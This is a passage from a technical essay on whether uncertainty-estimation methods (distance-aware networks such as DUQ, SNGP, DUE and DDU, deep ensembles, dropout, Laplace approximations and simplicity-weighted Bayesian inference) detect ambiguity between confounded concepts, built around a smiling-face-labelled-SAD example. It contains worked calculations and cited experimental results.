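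However, the 50% comes from the sizes of the regions. Suppose the word takes up a tenth of the image. Pasting a rectangle from a SAD image over just the word produces a smiling face marked SAD with a target of 90% "happy", even if the labeller meant the word. Pasting in an equally large piece of background from a SAD image would also give 90%, although nobody would consider the background a candidate concept. CutMix may therefore push the network towards the feature that covers more of the image, and any uncertainty the network learns from it isn't specific to ambiguity.

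This argument is based on how CutMix builds its images, not on measurements. In practice, CutMix places rectangles at random, and they will often cut through both the face and the word. A network might also learn to recognise the edges of pasted pieces and respond differently to intact photographs. A direct test would be to train networks on HappyFaces with and without CutMix, then compare their confidence on intact photographs of smiling faces marked SAD. Even a positive result would probably not extend to features that share the same pixels, such as a digit's colour and shape, because a rectangle that contains the whole digit includes both.

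## Feature collapse and uncertainty based on distance from the training data

Another family of methods lowers a network's confidence on inputs far from the training data. Unlike a temperature or a softened label, distance depends on the input, so a smiling face marked SAD might register as far from the training data even if its logit is large. This only works if the network's internal representation still encodes the feature that its answer doesn't depend on.

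### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if you scale up almost any input to a ReLU network far enough, the network's confidence approaches 100%. This result is one motivation for these methods.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and each logit is linear within a region, apart from a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path can't leave a region and return to it later. It must therefore end up in one region that extends to infinity. There the logit for class $k$ is

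$$\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, so its probability tends to 1. A fixed temperature only delays this.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect nearly every trained network to meet. The theorem also excludes directions in which two classes tie. The linear model in the running example has one region, so doubling the decoupled input $(2,-1)$ doubles its logit, as a temperature of 1/2 does. Along the direction $(1,-2)$, the two features cancel, so the confidence stays at 50% at any distance.

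Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. In experiments, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, both networks still classified nearly all the images with more than 95% confidence.

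This failure differs from confidence on decoupled inputs, which are often close to the training data. Both coordinates of $(2,-1)$ occur in training, and the model is confident there without any scaling.

The difference matters for the remedy that Hein and colleagues propose, which trains a network to assign equal probability to every class on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered average confidence from 82.5% to 10.0% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on photographs of house numbers. Average confidence stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10. A smiling face marked SAD is even more similar to the images its network was trained on.

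Hein and colleagues also prove that a network computing its logits from distances to the training points gives nearly equal probabilities to every class when an input is far from all of those points.

### Feature collapse

Distance between raw images is a poor measure of similarity, so most distance-based methods instead compare internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs before its final layer. This can fail when the network maps clearly different inputs to the same representation, a problem that van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

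Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping information that it doesn't need to predict the labels. In the running example, the representation $h(x) = x_1$ is enough to classify every training input. It maps both $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ to 2, so any distance computed from it places the decoupled input exactly on a training point. Later stages of the method can't recover the difference between the two inputs.

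Collapse can also be partial. The two-layer model multiplies each feature by $u_i$ once to get a hidden value and again to get the logit. At 99.9% training confidence, $u_1 \approx 1.86$ and $u_2 \approx 0.14$. The distance from $(2,1)$ to $(2,-1)$ is 45% of the distance between the two classes in the input, but less than 4% in the hidden values. The same process that gives $x_2$ little weight also puts the decoupled input close to the training data in the hidden values.

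Test accuracy doesn't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares two small networks trained on two moons, a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but the classes overlapped in one network's representation and stayed separate in the other's.

Some training objectives even reward collapse. In deep kernel learning, a network supplies the features for a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs. Its uncertainty normally grows with distance from the data. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, point out that the objective contains the penalty

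$$\log\big|K + \sigma^2 I\big|,$$

where $K$ lists the similarities between all pairs of training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. The determinant shrinks as the examples become more alike, so a network can reduce the penalty by giving different inputs similar features. In a two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a line, which moved a point from an empty area on top of one of the classes.

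### Preserving distances

The usual defence is to require that the representation roughly preserve distances. A representation $h$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The upper bound makes the representation smooth, so a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the features. A representation that maps every input to the same point also satisfies the upper bound, but the lower bound prevents this collapse.

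One way to encourage both properties is a two-sided gradient penalty, which pushes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input towards a length of 1, so that the output is neither too sensitive nor too insensitive. But this controls sensitivity in only one direction at each point. For example, $h(x) = x_1$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and so incurs no penalty, yet it discards $x_2$. The 2020 paper that used this penalty acknowledges the gap and describes its explanation of why the penalty helps as speculative.

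A second way uses residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ never changes by more than a fraction $c < 1$ of the change in its input, then

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+g(x)) - (x'+g(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Developers limit $c$ by spectral normalisation, which caps the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

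The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 1/2$, ten blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. In the running example, each block could multiply $x_1$ by 1.5 and $x_2$ by 0.5 and still meet its condition, but after ten blocks the points $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ would be only 0.002 apart.

In practice, developers often set a higher cap. The 2021 paper on deep kernel learning used a cap of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. But a cap above 1 no longer ensures any positive lower bound. Layers that reduce an image's resolution aren't bi-Lipschitz either, as that paper acknowledges. So researchers have to test experimentally whether these networks preserve distances.

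### Four distance-aware methods

The main methods differ in how they turn a representation into an uncertainty.

**DUQ** (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), from the 2020 paper that named feature collapse, gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$, roughly the average position of its training examples. It scores an input by

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

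where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The class with the highest score is the prediction. If even that score is low, no class fits well. DUQ uses the two-sided gradient penalty.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced **SNGP** (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process). SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. This adds little computation to each prediction.

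**DUE** (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), the 2021 method based on deep kernel learning, also combines residual connections with spectral normalisation but approximates the Gaussian process differently. SNGP's approximation can become too certain as the training set grows. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data, SNGP was very uncertain inside the gap when trained on 1,000 examples but almost certain when trained on a million. DUE was uncertain there in both cases.

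**Deep Deterministic Uncertainty** (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ordinary final layer. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian distribution to each class's features. Low density under these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right. The network's output probabilities indicate aleatoric uncertainty, but Mukhoti and colleagues advise trusting them only where the density is high.

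As in the mixup experiments, researchers usually measure by AUROC how well such methods separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. DUQ scored 0.955 when the familiar images showed clothing and the unfamiliar ones showed handwritten digits, compared with 0.843 for ordinary confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues compared several methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 25 runs:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
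|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU does as well as the ensemble with a fraction of the compute, but it is only modestly better than an ordinary network. DUQ does worse than the ordinary network on all three. In a separate comparison on house numbers, DUE scored 0.958, SNGP and DUQ each scored 0.940, and an ordinary network scored 0.932.

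The methods do much worse when unfamiliar images are hard to recognise as unfamiliar. On ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of images of objects outside the training classes, ordinary output probabilities did no better than chance. DDU scored 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one.

### Which component prevents collapse

The bi-Lipschitz constraint seems to matter a lot in some comparisons. DUQ scored 0.927 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with its gradient penalty and 0.861 without it, although the penalty also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In the DUE experiments, one version of deep kernel learning scored 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498, which is chance level, without it. A second version scored 0.958 with the constraint and 0.876 without it. However, both unconstrained versions also used a network without residual connections,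 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

A distance-aware final layer and a good representation seem to be useful only together. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, tested the two parts of SNGP separately on the two moons dataset. With spectral normalisation alone, the final layer still made the network confident far from the data. With the Gaussian process alone, the network was still confident where the representation had collapsed. Only the full method was uncertain away from the data.

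Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, examined the components in more detail, using DUE and a density-based method. They found that the residual connections were mainly responsible for preventing collapse. Another common remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input from its representation, didn't prevent it; some features irrelevant to the label still disappeared.

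Preventing collapse didn't reliably help either. The bi-Lipschitz constraint improved detection of unfamiliar images for networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, but not significantly for CIFAR-100 or medical images. It also made networks less accurate on shifted data. For example, a network trained on plain digits and forced to represent colour did worse on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that keeping irrelevant features can introduce spurious correlations.

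Pretraining made a larger difference. With DUE on CIFAR-100, pretraining on ImageNet raised the average detection score from 80.0 to 90.2. So a network may keep useful distinctions because it learned them for another task, even if no constraint forces it to.

The methods can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network. The paper attributes this failure to the gradient penalty, which it replaces with spectral normalisation.

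Some researchers have abandoned the Lipschitz constraint. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that a small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant concentrates the representations of inputs around their average, which encourages collapse. Like Franchi and colleagues, they instead compare each input to learned prototypes. Franchi and colleagues also train part of the network to predict the network's errors. Under perfect confounding, this can't reveal the neglected concept, because the network would make the same errors on the training data whichever concept it followed.

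### What distance registers on a decoupled input

Suppose a representation preserves distances perfectly. In the running example, $(2,-1)$ then lies 2 units from the nearest training point, $(2,1)$. Add a third feature, $x_3$, which is always 0 in training and is used by neither concept. The input $(2,1,2)$ also lies 2 units from the nearest training point, but both concepts label it $+1$, so it is novel without being ambiguous.

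A Gaussian process treats these two inputs almost identically. With $e^{-d^2/2}$ as the similarity between inputs at distance $d$, a process fitted to the training labels $+1$ and $-1$ predicts 0.135 on both $(2,-1,0)$ and $(2,1,2)$, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Its standard deviation before fitting is 1, so it is almost as uncertain as it can be. This high uncertainty is appropriate for the decoupled input, but it is equally high for an input whose label isn't in dispute.

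Liu and colleagues justify this behaviour by asking which predictions have the best worst-case score if the true labels outside the training domain could be anything. For the Brier score and the log loss, the best predictions follow the model inside the domain and give every class the same probability outside it. If the domain contains only the combinations seen in training, a smiling face marked SAD should therefore get 50%, as it would from a learner that recognised the ambiguity. But the same rule also gives 50% to a smiling face marked HAPPY and photographed underwater, even though the expression and the word agree.

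DDU's Gaussians refine the measure by comparing each change with the variation seen in training. If $x_3$ normally varied by about 1 within a class and $x_2$ by only 0.1, a change of 2 units would be ordinary for $x_3$ but extraordinary for $x_2$. This could prevent alarms about things like hairstyle, which varies across the training faces, but not about something that never varied in training, such as the lighting in photographs that all come from one studio.

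Small features are a further problem for distance-based uncertainty. If the weak feature had size 0.1 instead of 1, the decoupled input would be only 0.2 units from a training point. Small features are also harder for a network to use, so the features it underuses will often be the ones that contribute least to distance.

A more informative check would test whether the feature that changed predicts the label by itself. In the running example, $x_2$ predicts the label by itself, but $x_3$ doesn't. However, a single distance doesn't show which feature changed, and the features inside a real network rarely correspond so neatly to candidate concepts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, lists a related limitation of methods such as SNGP, DUQ, DUE and DDU. They do not represent "multi-modal epistemic uncertainty", which means they can't express that several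 distinct explanations of the data are still possible. The methods remain in use, and the software library *probly* (2026) includes DUQ and DDU.

A warning that contains no information about concepts can still be useful if a person responds to it. Mukhoti and colleagues used DDU to select images for a human to label from a collection with sixty ambiguous handwritten digits for every clear one. With 240 labels, the network reached 70% accuracy. When images were selected using a network's ordinary output probabilities instead, accuracy never rose above about 50%, because this method also tends to select digits that are inherently unclear.

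In HappyFaces, a system of this kind might ask about a smiling face marked SAD, but it might just as easily ask about the underwater photograph. Someone answering many such questions might not notice that one of them is about what all the earlier labels meant.

### Familiar features in new combinations

A decoupled input often consists entirely of familiar parts, so a distance-based method has to detect that the combination is new. This matters in a medical task from the DUE experiments, where a model estimates how much a treatment helps a certain kind of patient. The model needs data on similar patients with and without the treatment. If one group is missing, the combination of patient and treatment may be new even though each is familiar.

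DUE predicted the effect of treatment from about 750 patient records and referred the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty to an expert. Its error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred cases at random. The uncertainty was informative, although some of the referred patients may have been unusual or hard to predict. Each patient record is also a short list of measurements, so changing one can noticeably affect its distance from the training data.

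Images have far more dimensions, and a new combination may hardly register. As an illustration, suppose that two photographs of different people typically lie 25 units apart when every pixel counts equally, and that changing only the expression moves a photograph by 4 units. If these differences are independent, their squares add. A smiling face marked SAD then lies about

$$\sqrt{25^2 + 4^2} \approx 25.3$$

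units from a typical unsmiling face marked SAD, only 1% further than an ordinary test image. A change in lighting that moves a photograph by 10 units would increase the distance to about 26.9, or by 8%. A detector sensitive enough to notice the new combination would therefore raise many alarms about lighting. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general: the differences between people involve many more pixels than a smile does.

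Franchi and colleagues make a similar objection to preserving distances in the input. They note that most examples in high-dimensional spaces are about equally far from each other, so the distance between two inputs indicates little about how similar they are. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by assuming a distance that reflects meaning. Two sentences should be close if they mean similar things, not if they share most of their letters. But choosing a distance that gives the right weight to both the word and the expression already requires some idea of which features might matter.

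A learned representation could help if it discarded the differences between individual faces but kept expression and text. Training on the labels encourages a network to discard identity, but does little to preserve expression once the network can read the word. A strict bi-Lipschitz constraint would preserve expression, but also everything else, including identity and lighting. Pretraining seems more promising, since a network that has learned to recognise many kinds of image may already represent expressions. However, the gains that Charpentier and colleagues measured were for whole data sets of unfamiliar images, and a network could score well on such a test and still place a smiling face marked SAD close to its training data.

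## What repeated training and standard ensembles report

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks that differ only in their random seed, and developers treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. This disagreement could be more informative than distance. Suppose some networks call a smiling face marked SAD "happy" and others call it "sad", while all agree about the smiling face marked HAPPY and photographed underwater. The disagreement would identify the image on which the two concepts conflict. But this works only if different runs learn different concepts.

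### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly it spreads probability over the labels. For a prediction $p$ that gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two labels has 1 bit. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks predicts $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

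$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label $Y$ and a randomly chosen member $\Theta$. It measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

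The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for a few two-class ensembles.

| Members' probabilities of "happy" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| half 100%, half 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| all 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half 90%, half 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| all 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the average prediction is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's prediction is certain, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit counts as epistemic. In the second row, the members' predictions agree and the formula gives zero for both kinds of uncertainty, whether or not the predictions are correct.

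*Trust Me, I Know the Way* uses a coin example to discuss whether confident disagreement should count as the greatest possible ignorance. One person thinks every degree of bias is equally likely, and another is sure that the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which. The formula gives the first person 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the second a full bit. For concept ambiguity, the higher score for the second person seems right, because each concept gives a definite label and only the choice of concept is uncertain.

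The last row of the table shows a problem with the formula. A classifier that reflected the ambiguity would output 50% for a smiling face marked SAD. For an ensemble of such classifiers, the formula would classify all the uncertainty as aleatoric and none as epistemic, although one more label could remove it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) similarly objects that the average entropy of the members includes any epistemic uncertainty they all share, so disagreement doesn't measure all the epistemic uncertainty.

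In the running example, an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty on the decoupled input depends on how similar the two features are in size. When both features had size 1, the two-layer model followed whichever had the larger starting weight. If half the members follow each feature, with logits of 4.14 and $-4.14$ on the decoupled input, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.88 bits. When the sizes are 2 and 1, two members can agree even if one starts with twice as much weight on the strong feature as on the weak one and the other starts with the reverse. They give the decoupled input $(2,-1)$ the same label with confidences of 99.90% and 99.88%, so their epistemic uncertainty is only about three millionths of a bit.

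In intermediate cases, a few runs follow the less common concept. If one run in ten does so, all five members of an ensemble will follow the same concept 59% of the time, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one such run.

### Ensembles that share the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles of fully connected networks on two artificial data sets. In the first, every coordinate was a 5-slab, so all the features were equally simple and each determined the label perfectly. The second had one linear coordinate and many 7-slabs. The slabs again determined the label perfectly, but the linear coordinate was uninformative in half the examples, so it allowed at most 75% accuracy. They kept both training sets small enough that single networks overfitted and reached only about 75% test accuracy.

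On the first data set, separately trained networks relied on different slabs. Averaging five of them improved accuracy by roughly 15%, and averaging ten improved it by roughly 20%. On the second data set, every network relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues measured accuracy here, not mutual information, and the linear coordinate in the second data set was far from a perfect predictor. For perfect confounding, they state briefly that an ensemble still ignores all the complex features. This follows from the experiments on single networks, because if randomising the slabs leaves each member's logits essentially unchanged, it leaves their average essentially unchanged too. An ensemble trained on those data would be confident and unanimous on a decoupled input, even when all 49 slabs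 contradict the linear coordinate.

The networks trained on equally simple slabs would probably disagree on decoupled inputs, as a developer would want. But since averaging improved their accuracy so much, they must also have disagreed on many ordinary test examples. With so little training data, their disagreement wouldn't be specific to conflicts between concepts.

### Near-total disagreement on uncoloured digits

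*Trust Me, I Know the Way* seems to show the opposite. It reports near-maximal disagreement in ensembles trained on data with a perfect shortcut. The researchers sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 images. In one version of the data, the whole image was red, green or blue according to its class. In another, only one pixel in the top left corner was coloured this way. The shortcut was present in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The test images were uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had never seen.

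The ensemble members gave conflicting answers on most of the test images in the published plots when colour was present in 95% or 100% of the training images, and each member was almost completely certain. Without any shortcut, both confidence and disagreement varied widely from image to image. The single pixel had a weaker effect than full colour, and hardly any at 50%. When the pixel was present in every training image, the members disagreed at first but agreed again later in training, which the researchers call a sort of model collapse.

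With three classes and three ensemble members that are each certain of their answer, mutual information reaches its maximum only when all three answers differ. If two members agree against the third, it is only 58% of the maximum. However, the plots show only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence. Three certain members choosing classes at random would give three different answers on 22% of images, so the plots could show near-total disagreement even if the members agreed more often on the remaining images.

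The researchers suggest that predictions conflict because at most one member can have found the true relationship, so the others must have found spurious ones. But the members can't be disagreeing about whether to follow colour or the shape of the digit, because neither rule gives an answer for this image. A zero belongs to none of the three classes, so the shape rule gives it no correct label, and the colour rule doesn't apply because the image has no colour.

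A simpler explanation is that all three members learned the colour rule but extended it differently to images without colour. Suppose each class has a logit of about 30 when its colour is present. A white stroke contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so all three logits are about 30. If chance differences between the weights make them 31, 27 and 26, the network is 98% confident in the first class. In another run, similarly small differences could favour the second class. These numbers are invented, but they show how networks that share a shortcut can still give confident, conflicting answers when the colour cue is missing.

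The accuracy figures support this explanation. On uncoloured digits from the trained classes, the ensemble was right 97% of the time when training had included no shortcut, but only 41% when colour had perfectly predicted the class. Guessing would give 33%. The researchers say the models had learned little of the stable pattern. Disagreement was generally weaker on these familiar digits than on zeros, though it remained high among the least confident predictions of the colour-trained ensembles.

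The single pixel left more of the digit rule intact. When the pixel was perfect, accuracy without it rose from 57% early in training to 68% at the end. The members may have come to agree about zeros because they all fell back on similar shapes, but this is only a guess, since the standard error of the final figure is 11 points.

A direct test would use a red 7, whose colour indicates the first class and whose shape indicates the third. The published tests contain no such image. If all the ensemble members follow colour, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks did, they should agree that the image belongs to the first class, and the ensemble should show almost no epistemic uncertainty.

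The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Shah and colleagues kept the simple feature in the image and made other features contradict it, while the digit experiment removed the simple feature. Networks that would all agree when a shortcut is present can disagree when it is missing. The digit paper allows for this, noting that shortcut learning may produce no conflict if every member learns the same shortcut. It also warns against taking uncertainty estimates at face value, because the same unfamiliar zeros produced strong disagreement in one ensemble and weak evidence of anything unusual in another.

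Ensembles of five gave similar results for full colour. With five members and three classes, the most even possible split is 2–2–1, which gives 96% of the maximum. This larger test does not change which rule the members follow.

### Dropout and Laplace approximations

Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so developers often estimate variation around a single trained network instead. Monte Carlo dropout evaluates the same input several times, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and treats the predictions as an ensemble. A Laplace approximation replaces the trained weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on them, which is wider in directions where changing the weights affects the fit less. Its last-layer version does this only for the final layer and keeps the rest fixed.

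Dropout reveals little about a feature the network has neglected. In the two-layer model at 99.9% training confidence, switching off the strong feature's hidden unit leaves a probability close to 50%, whether the input is $(2,1)$ or $(2,-1)$. Switching off the weak feature's unit barely changes the probability for either input. The spread of predictions is therefore nearly the same for both inputs.

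These weights come from training without dropout. Dropout would help in a model this small, because removing the strong feature's only unit would leave errors for the weak feature to correct. In larger networks, many units can carry the strong feature, so dropping units at random rarely removes it. That may be why Shah and colleagues found that changing the dropout rate made no difference.

A Laplace approximation can do better if both features reach the weights it varies. The training data in the running example determine only $2w_1 + w_2$, so the Gaussian is as wide as the prior along the direction $(1,-2)$. With 1,000 examples and a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, averaging over the approximation lowers the linear model's confidence on $(2,-1)$ from about 98% to 94%. Confidence on the training inputs barely changes. But like distance, the method can also give high uncertainty on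 inputs where the two concepts agree. On the input $(2,1,2)$, where they agree but a third feature is new, the logit has a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 1.9 on the decoupled input $(2,-1)$.

The last-layer version loses most of this benefit when the representation has partly collapsed. The two-layer model's hidden values are about $(3.72, 0.14)$ for the training input and $(3.72, -0.14)$ for the decoupled input. With the same prior and number of examples, the standard deviation of the logit is about 1.0 for both inputs.

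In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied a Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights of the language model Phi-2. LoRA weights are a small set of weights added to a large model and trained to adapt it. The model's uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They think this is because the pretraining dataset was so much larger. Their test didn't involve confounded concepts.

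### Disagreement in larger models

In theory, a larger network should have more epistemic uncertainty for a given amount of data, because it can fit the data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, often found the opposite. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the size of the networks and of the training set. They also tested dropout with 30 samples per input. On digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On photographs, it was lowest for large networks trained on few examples, where they had expected it to be highest.

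This also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. When networks were large and data was scarce, ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 were sometimes more uncertain about familiar photographs than about house numbers, so using epistemic uncertainty to find the unfamiliar images did worse than chance. The same happened with small networks and a lot of data. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain either result.

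One possible reason for the decline is that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller predictors. If each network averages $n$ independent predictions, the variance between networks is proportional to $1/n$. In an extreme case, half the predictors inside every network might follow the face and half the word. Each network would then output 50% for a smiling face marked SAD, and the formula would classify all the uncertainty as aleatoric. A developer would see this uncertainty in the total but not in the epistemic part.

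The decline isn't universal. Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers but stayed roughly flat in ResNets with dropout. In ResNets trained with IVON, an optimiser that learns a distribution over the weights, it rose with size, as theory predicts. They suggest that extra parameters often add new ways to write the same function, such as swapping two hidden units, rather than new functions. Results for one architecture or method therefore don't carry over reliably to another.

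For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a slow decline rather than a collapse. They compared families of public models, including some that differed only in their random seed, and trained small character-level models of their own. They measured disagreement by how much pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss. If $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\mathrm{ens}}$ the ensemble's loss and $E$ the loss that no model could avoid, then

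$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\mathrm{ens}}) + (L_{\mathrm{ens}} - E).$$

The avoidable loss has a visible part, which disagreement between ensemble members exposes, and an invisible part, which includes the errors that all members share. The visible part shrank in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making a model ten times as large therefore reduces it by 17% to 37%. The invisible part shrank faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss.

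That is encouraging for ensembles in general, but it doesn't extend to perfectly confounded concepts. On data like the training data, following the wrong concept adds no loss, so the choice appears in neither part. On a smiling face marked SAD, five text readers that each give "sad" 99.9% would have an average loss of 6.9 if the labeller meant the face. The ensemble's loss would also be 6.9, so the entire error would be in the invisible part.

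Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that ensemble members were less diverse the longer they trained together before separating. They expect this to limit ensembles of LoRA weights and methods that explore around one trained solution. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times could therefore leave every member with the same preference between two concepts. This doesn't always happen. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, and the copies differed widely in how much they relied on shared words.

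## Whether exact Bayesian inference with a preference for simplicity would report the ambiguity

A Bayesian learner doesn't have to commit to one concept. It starts with a probability for every hypothesis, called the prior. It multiplies each one by the probability that hypothesis gives to the observed labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. Any hypothesis that fits the data keeps some weight, so the method seems well suited to reporting that two concepts are still possible. Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations only approximate this calculation. Exact inference might report the ambiguity where they fail to, but that depends almost entirely on the prior.

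### Posterior odds when both concepts fit

Suppose the text rule $T$ and the expression rule $E$ both predict every HappyFaces training label $D$ with certainty. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid T)} \cdot \frac{P(E)}{P(T)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(T)}.$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds, and a million more images of the same kind would not change them. Random mistakes in the labels make no difference either, provided both hypotheses assume the same error rate.

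The best-known prior that favours simplicity comes from Solomonoff's theory of induction. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines the probability of a string of data as a sum over all programs whose output begins with that string, where a program of $\ell$ bits contributes $2^{-\ell}$. If we count only the shortest program for each concept, a concept that takes $k$ more bits to describe than its rival starts with odds of $1:2^k$. Under perfect confounding, the data don't change those odds, so the longer concept's share of the weight is $1/(1+2^k)$.

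| Extra bits for the complex concept | Odds against it | Weight it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2:1 | 33% |
| 4 | 16:1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 32:1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1,024:1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576:1 | about one in a million |

Each concept gives a definite label, so the last column is also the probability that the complex concept's label is correct for a decoupled input. If the expression rule takes ten more bits than the text rule, the learner is 99.9% confident that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad". An ordinary network could easily be as confident. A system that asks a human whenever the less likely label has more than 5% of the weight would ask at a gap of four bits but not at five. A four-bit gap is very small, since ordinary text encodings use eight bits for a single letter.

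Choosing the hypothesis with the minimum description length (MDL) goes further and discards the rival. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example with graphs. The intended rule is that two marked points lie on the same cycle, exactly half its length apart. In training, the shorter rule "the two points are connected" always gives the same answer as the intended rule, so MDL may select it. The shorter rule then fails on connected graphs where the points aren't opposite each other.

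Exact inference does have an advantage over that, because it still gives the complex concept some probability, which a label for a decoupled input can raise. If labels are never wrong, one such label is enough to decide between the concepts, however large the gap. If 10% of labels are wrong, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the concept it supports by 9, or about 3.2 bits. Four labels supporting the complex concept would then overturn a ten-bit gap, and seven would overturn a twenty-bit gap. But somebody has to supply those labels, and at these gaps the learner's own output gives nobody a reason to.

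### The choice of description language

The size of the gap depends on the choice of universal machine as well as on the two concepts. Troiani and Murfet fix one universal machine as a reference and measure every program's length on it. Lengths on another universal machine would differ, but by at most a constant, because each machine can simulate the other after reading a suitable translation program.

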